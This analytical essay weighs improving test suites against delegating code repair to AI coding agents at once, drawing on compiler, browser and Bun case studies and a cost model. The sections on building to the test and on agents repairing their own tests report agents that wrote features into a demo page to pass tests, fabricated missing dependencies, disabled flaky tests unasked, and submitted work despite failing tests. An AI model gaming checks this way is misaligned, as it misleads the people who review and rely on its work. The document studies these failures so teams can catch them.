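Filters throw away good repairs along with bad ones, so a team may prefer to improve the tests instead. Some developers would finish that work before giving an agent any tasks. Others start the agent at once and correct its errors as they appear, or have it work on the tests first. The most detailed accounts come from people who used agents to build or port software, and their advice applies only partly to repair.

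### The case for better tests first

Nicholas Carlini makes the best-known argument for improving the signal first in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch over two weeks, without supervising each step. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000. Each agent chose its own next task, and its choices depended heavily on which tests were failing. Carlini concluded that the check on an agent's work must be "nearly perfect", or the agent will solve the wrong problem.

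In *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, Pan proposes setting a limit on flakiness and keeping autonomous agents out of any repository that exceeds it. A maintainer of the open-source infrastructure project KubeStellar recommends the same sequence as a general rule in CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026): "measurement first, automation second".

Perhaps the best reason to improve the signal first is the harm done by false passes. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes agents that change code across thousands of software components, and ranks their failures. Failing to produce a patch is a minor annoyance. A patch that fails the tests wastes an engineer's time. The worst failure is a wrong patch that passes, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among so many changes and it may break the product. Better tests reduce this kind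 of failure and can be reused to check later patches.

### The case for starting now

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used the company's Codex agent to build an internal product from an empty repository. In five months, Codex wrote about a million lines of code, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Few checks could block a merge, and the team often handled flaky test failures by rerunning the tests later. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but warns that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes.

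Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, came to a similar view at the software company Cursor, where agents built a web browser at up to 1,000 commits an hour. At first, Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo could stop the whole system. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. After Cursor relaxed the rule, the error rate stayed "small and constant", though Lin gives no figure. Lin suggests keeping a separate branch for releases, where an agent cleans up the remaining errors.

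Much of the trouble at Cursor came from false failures. An agent whose change was correct saw a failure that another agent had caused, and started editing code unrelated to its task. This is a good reason not to block a patch because of another agent's mistake, but a weaker reason to accept wrong patches, since a team can often tell whether the patch caused a failure by running the failed test without it.

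Corrections sometimes took a lot of time at OpenAI too. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code, until it gave much of that work to Codex as well. A wrong merge also did limited damage in both projects, because OpenAI's product was an internal beta with some outside testers and Cursor never intended its browser for outside use.

### The case for starting the agent on the tests

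Agents are well suited to the repeated runs that flaky tests require. Pan points out that when agents run the suite on unchanged code, they also produce the data that identifies flaky tests. According to Pan, the software company Kong gave agents its 15 flakiest tests, and they fixed 12 in a week and a half. Two of the supposedly flaky tests had exposed real bugs. The payments company Stripe uses agents in a similar way on a larger scale. According to Stripe's *Minions*, when the company's systems detect a flaky test, they open a ticket with a button that sends an agent to repair it.

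An agent can also repair faults that a new kind of test has exposed. Carlini's compiler passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites, but John Regehr found that it still translated some programs wrongly. He used YARPGen, which writes random programs for testing compilers, and asked Codex to fix each bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 random programs exposed no more bugs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that finds defects with random inputs and code audits, then gives repair agents a record designed to help them locate each one. The agents repaired every defect the system detected.

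Both are true repair work, and they are the best evidence for improving the signal before delegating. But compilers are unusually easy to test with random programs, because another compiler can usually supply the right answer. Most business software has no second version to compare with, although some of its rules can still be tested on random inputs. If an agent had tested `split_bill` on random amounts and checked only that the shares add up to the total, it would soon have found a case like 1,001 cents.

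### Bun and its existing tests

Sometimes a team already has good tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, they make about 1.4 million assertions.

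Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on every platform. Nobody skipped or deleted a test, and Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running. At least two other copies of Claude also looked for bugs in each piece of work, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all since fixed. In one, a necessary line of code sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from the version users receive, so only the debug version worked. After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail. The fuzzer sends each bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. This process had led to about 15 pull requests by July.

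Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the test suite had missed many bugs in the old code, so it should not have been trusted with a million new lines. Sumner's own account supports the claim about missed bugs, since the new version fixes 128 that are still present in the last Zig release. But the port needed less from its tests than Kelley suggests, because they only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, bugs included, and reviewers could compare the two versions file by file. A repair, however, is supposed to change what the program does, so an existing suite can check only the behaviour that should stay the same.

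Neither writer is neutral. Kelley created Zig, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison (2026) found the new version inside an installed copy of Claude Code, so it is at least in real use.

### Does the order itself matter?

None of these accounts compares one order of work with another, and they differ less in practice than in their advice. Carlini kept improving the tests while the agents worked, by watching for mistakes and writing tests to catch them. Carlini added a system that enforced the tests on every commit only near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in building Linux, Carlini wrote a check that built most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler, to identify the files that contained the fault. Nobody could have planned all of these tests before seeing what went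 wrong.

Lopopolo's team did a good deal of early work on its signals. Progress was slow at first because Codex had too little to work with, so the engineers gave it access to the running product, its logs and its performance measurements. They also wrote automatic checks on the structure of the code, which Lopopolo calls "an early prerequisite". Sumner could start quickly because Bun's developers had built the test suite over several years.

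No experiment appears to have directly compared improving the tests first with delegating immediately. Researchers could do this by improving the tests first in half of a set of similar repositories, starting agents immediately in the rest, and counting good repairs and damage over the same period. ExecCritic shows that accurate tests can improve an agent's repairs and poor ones can make them worse, while *To Run or Not to Run* found that two commercial agents performed only slightly worse when they could hardly run tests. Both studies measured the use of tests during a repair, not their value in deciding what to merge.

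Better tests can also make other parts of the work worse. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from a website toolkit as a reusable library. In six runs the agents had no access to the official tests, and in 12 they could run all 222 and see which failed, but not see the test code. The tests were accurate, but they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

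All six runs without the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with the tests, 11 passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those, the agent had written at least one major feature, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version of that feature was missing or unused. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with the tests, and Claude in two of its six. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused versions, the test results did not change.

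This was a port with only 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is in repair. But a repair also has requirements that tests seldom cover, such as putting the change where other code can use it. Modular, a company that makes developer tools, saw signs of the same tendency in Carlini's compiler, where several design choices seemed to favour passing tests over building something general.

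A team may also get more from the tests it already has by enforcing them. In at least 43 of 300 failures in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent saw a test fail, last described it as still failing, and submitted the work anyway. Spotify's system prevents this by rerunning its checks before it opens a pull request, and opens none if a check fails. A team can add that rule without writing new tests, provided it deals with flaky and over-strict tests first.

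### Letting an agent repair its own tests

An agent can pass a test by changing the code or by changing the conditions of the test. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software projects so that their tests would run. When a required library was missing, some agents wrote a replacement for it, and the tests passed only because of that replacement. Instructions not to do this reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. Spotify had a related problem with agents that disabled flaky tests without being asked. It added a model that compares each change with the original request. This model rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent then corrects its work about half the time. Spotify had not yet measured how accurate the model is.

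Tests can also become weaker without an intention to cheat. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other commits. Mocks are often the right choice, but a test that replaces a shop's payment service with a mock will still pass if the shop's code no longer works with the real service.

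The risk of letting agents improve the tests depends on where the right answers come from. Regehr's random programs and Bun's old behaviour gave the agents an outside standard that they could not meet by editing an expected value. An agent that writes new tests from a bug report has to supply the expected answers itself. It seems reasonable to let agents look for flaky tests, write random inputs and improve error messages with light supervision, while a person approves any change to what a test requires.

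Several precautions make this safer. One agent can write the tests and another the repair, as in Tao and colleagues' ExecCritic. The team can also run mutation testing before and after an agent revises the tests, to see whether the revised suite catches fewer planted faults. The team should also hold back some tests because, as Wu and colleagues point out, once an agent has used a test to revise its patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is right.

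### What better tests are worth

Suppose a team has 200 faults to repair and its agent repairs 60 per cent of them correctly. The tests pass 95 per cent of correct patches and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the team merges whatever passes. It will merge 114 correct patches and 16 wrong ones. If better tests pass only 5 per cent of wrong patches, the team will merge 4 wrong ones instead. If each wrong merge takes ten more hours to deal with than a rejected patch, the better tests save 120 hours.

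In general, let *N* be the number of faults, *p* the share of patches that are right and *H* the hours lost per wrong merge. Cutting the false-pass rate from *a*₀ to *a*₁ saves

*N* × (1 − *p*) × (*a*₀ − *a*₁) × *H*.

The table gives the saving in hours for the same agent and the same improvement in the tests.

| Harm per wrong merge | 20 faults | 200 faults | 2,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |
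| 10 hours | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 100 hours | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

If improving the tests takes 100 hours and each wrong merge wastes ten, the improvement saves time overall with 200 faults to repair, but not with 20. This assumes the work is done only once, as when repairing the test environment. Other work grows with the number of faults. If a person spends 20 minutes per fault confirming what the repaired program should do, 200 faults take 67 hours. This kind of work saves time overall only if a wrong merge wastes more than about five and a half hours, however many faults there are.

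The saving also shrinks if the new tests are too strict. If they pass only 85 per cent of correct patches instead of 95, the team loses 12 good repairs. Writing those by hand, at three hours each, takes 36 hours off the 120 saved.

A better agent reduces the value of better tests. If the agent gets 90 per cent of patches right, the original tests let through only 4 wrong ones, as many as the improved tests do with the 60 per cent agent. Improving the tests as well would save another 30 hours, and perhaps more in practice, because a stronger agent's mistakes can be harder to catch.

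### When to wait and when to start

Better tests are worth having because they save 120 hours, but whether the team should wait for them depends on whether the agent already does more good than harm. Suppose each correct merge saves a developer three hours. With the original tests, the 114 correct merges save 342 hours and the 16 wrong ones lose 160, for a net gain of 182 hours before subtracting reviews and computing. The team could therefore start now and still benefit, provided reviews and computing don't use up that gain.

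The gain from delegating depends on how much time each wrong merge loses. With the original tests, the gain disappears once a wrong merge loses the team more than about 21 hours (342 divided by 16). With the better tests, it disappears above about 86 hours. If the loss falls between those two figures, the team should wait for the better tests. Above 86 hours, a person needs to check every patch thoroughly or do the repair, even with the better tests.

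The answer changes with a weaker agent, even if each wrong merge still loses the team ten hours. If only 20 per cent of the agent's patches are right, the team merges 38 right patches and 32 wrong ones, and loses about 206 hours. With the better tests, it merges only 8 wrong patches and gains 34 hours. This team should wait until it has the better tests before delegating the work, or find a better agent.

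Even when it is worth delegating the work immediately, a short wait to improve the tests may be better. In the main example, waiting avoids 12 wrong merges but delays 114 good repairs. It saves 120 hours, or just over an hour for each delayed repair. The team should wait if leaving a typical fault open while it improves the tests does less harm than losing that much time, but it should start if customers are losing orders in the meantime. This comparison assumes that the team can write better tests without seeing the agent's mistakes, and Carlini's experience suggests that it often can't.

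Many teams will do better by delegating only part of the work at first. Suppose a wrong merge causes two hours of harm for 150 of the 200 faults, such as mistakes in page layout, and 34 hours for the other 50, which affect payments. The average is still ten hours. If the agent is equally good at both groups, it will cause 24 hours of harm on the first and 136 on the second. By holding back the payment faults until the tests improve, the team avoids 85 per cent of the harm and still gets three quarters of the good repairs immediately.

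Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority in this way, one type of action at a time, and not treating success with one type as evidence about another. For example, repairing 100 layout faults is little evidence that an agent can handle payments.

Stripe is the clearest example of limited delegation in an established codebase. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that the company was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by agents and all reviewed by people. Stripe already had over three million tests. If an agent's patch fails them, the agent gets one more attempt before the work goes back to a person. Stripe chose this limit because test runs take time and money and further rounds bring smaller gains. The limit also restricts how much good code an agent can damage after a false failure. Stripe does not report how many wrong patches it merges,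 so its results can't show whether its tests are good enough to allow less review.

### What to measure first

A team can't use these conditions without rough values for its own agent and tests. It can get most of them by giving the agent old faults that people have already repaired, using the code as it was before each repair and hiding the later history. People who know the code should judge the patches, including those that fail the tests. The team needs to know:

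- **The share of patches that are right** before any test has filtered them, counted separately for each type of fault.
- **The share of wrong patches that pass.** Looking only at merged patches will not give this figure, because it leaves out the wrong patches that the tests caught.
- **The share of right patches that fail.** Running the suite repeatedly on unchanged code shows how much of this is random.
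- **The cost of a wrong merge and the value of a right one**, including the time to find the fault, undo the damage and repair it again.
- **The number of suitable faults** the team expects over the life of the tests, and what it costs to leave them open.

Small trials give only rough answers. With 50 old faults, the agent in the example would write about 20 wrong patches, and 4 of those would pass. The true rate of false passes could plausibly be from 8 to 42 per cent. That may be enough to rule out a very weak suite, but the range is too wide to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 30. Deliberately wrong patches give a more precise figure for less work. If 40 out of 200 pass, the range narrows to between 15 and 26 per cent, although planted mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's own.

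The harm per wrong merge is usually harder to estimate than the error rates, and a few serious incidents may account for most of that harm. A team with no record of past incidents can work backwards from the balance points instead. In the example, it only needs to decide whether the harm from a typical wrong merge is more or less than 21 hours.
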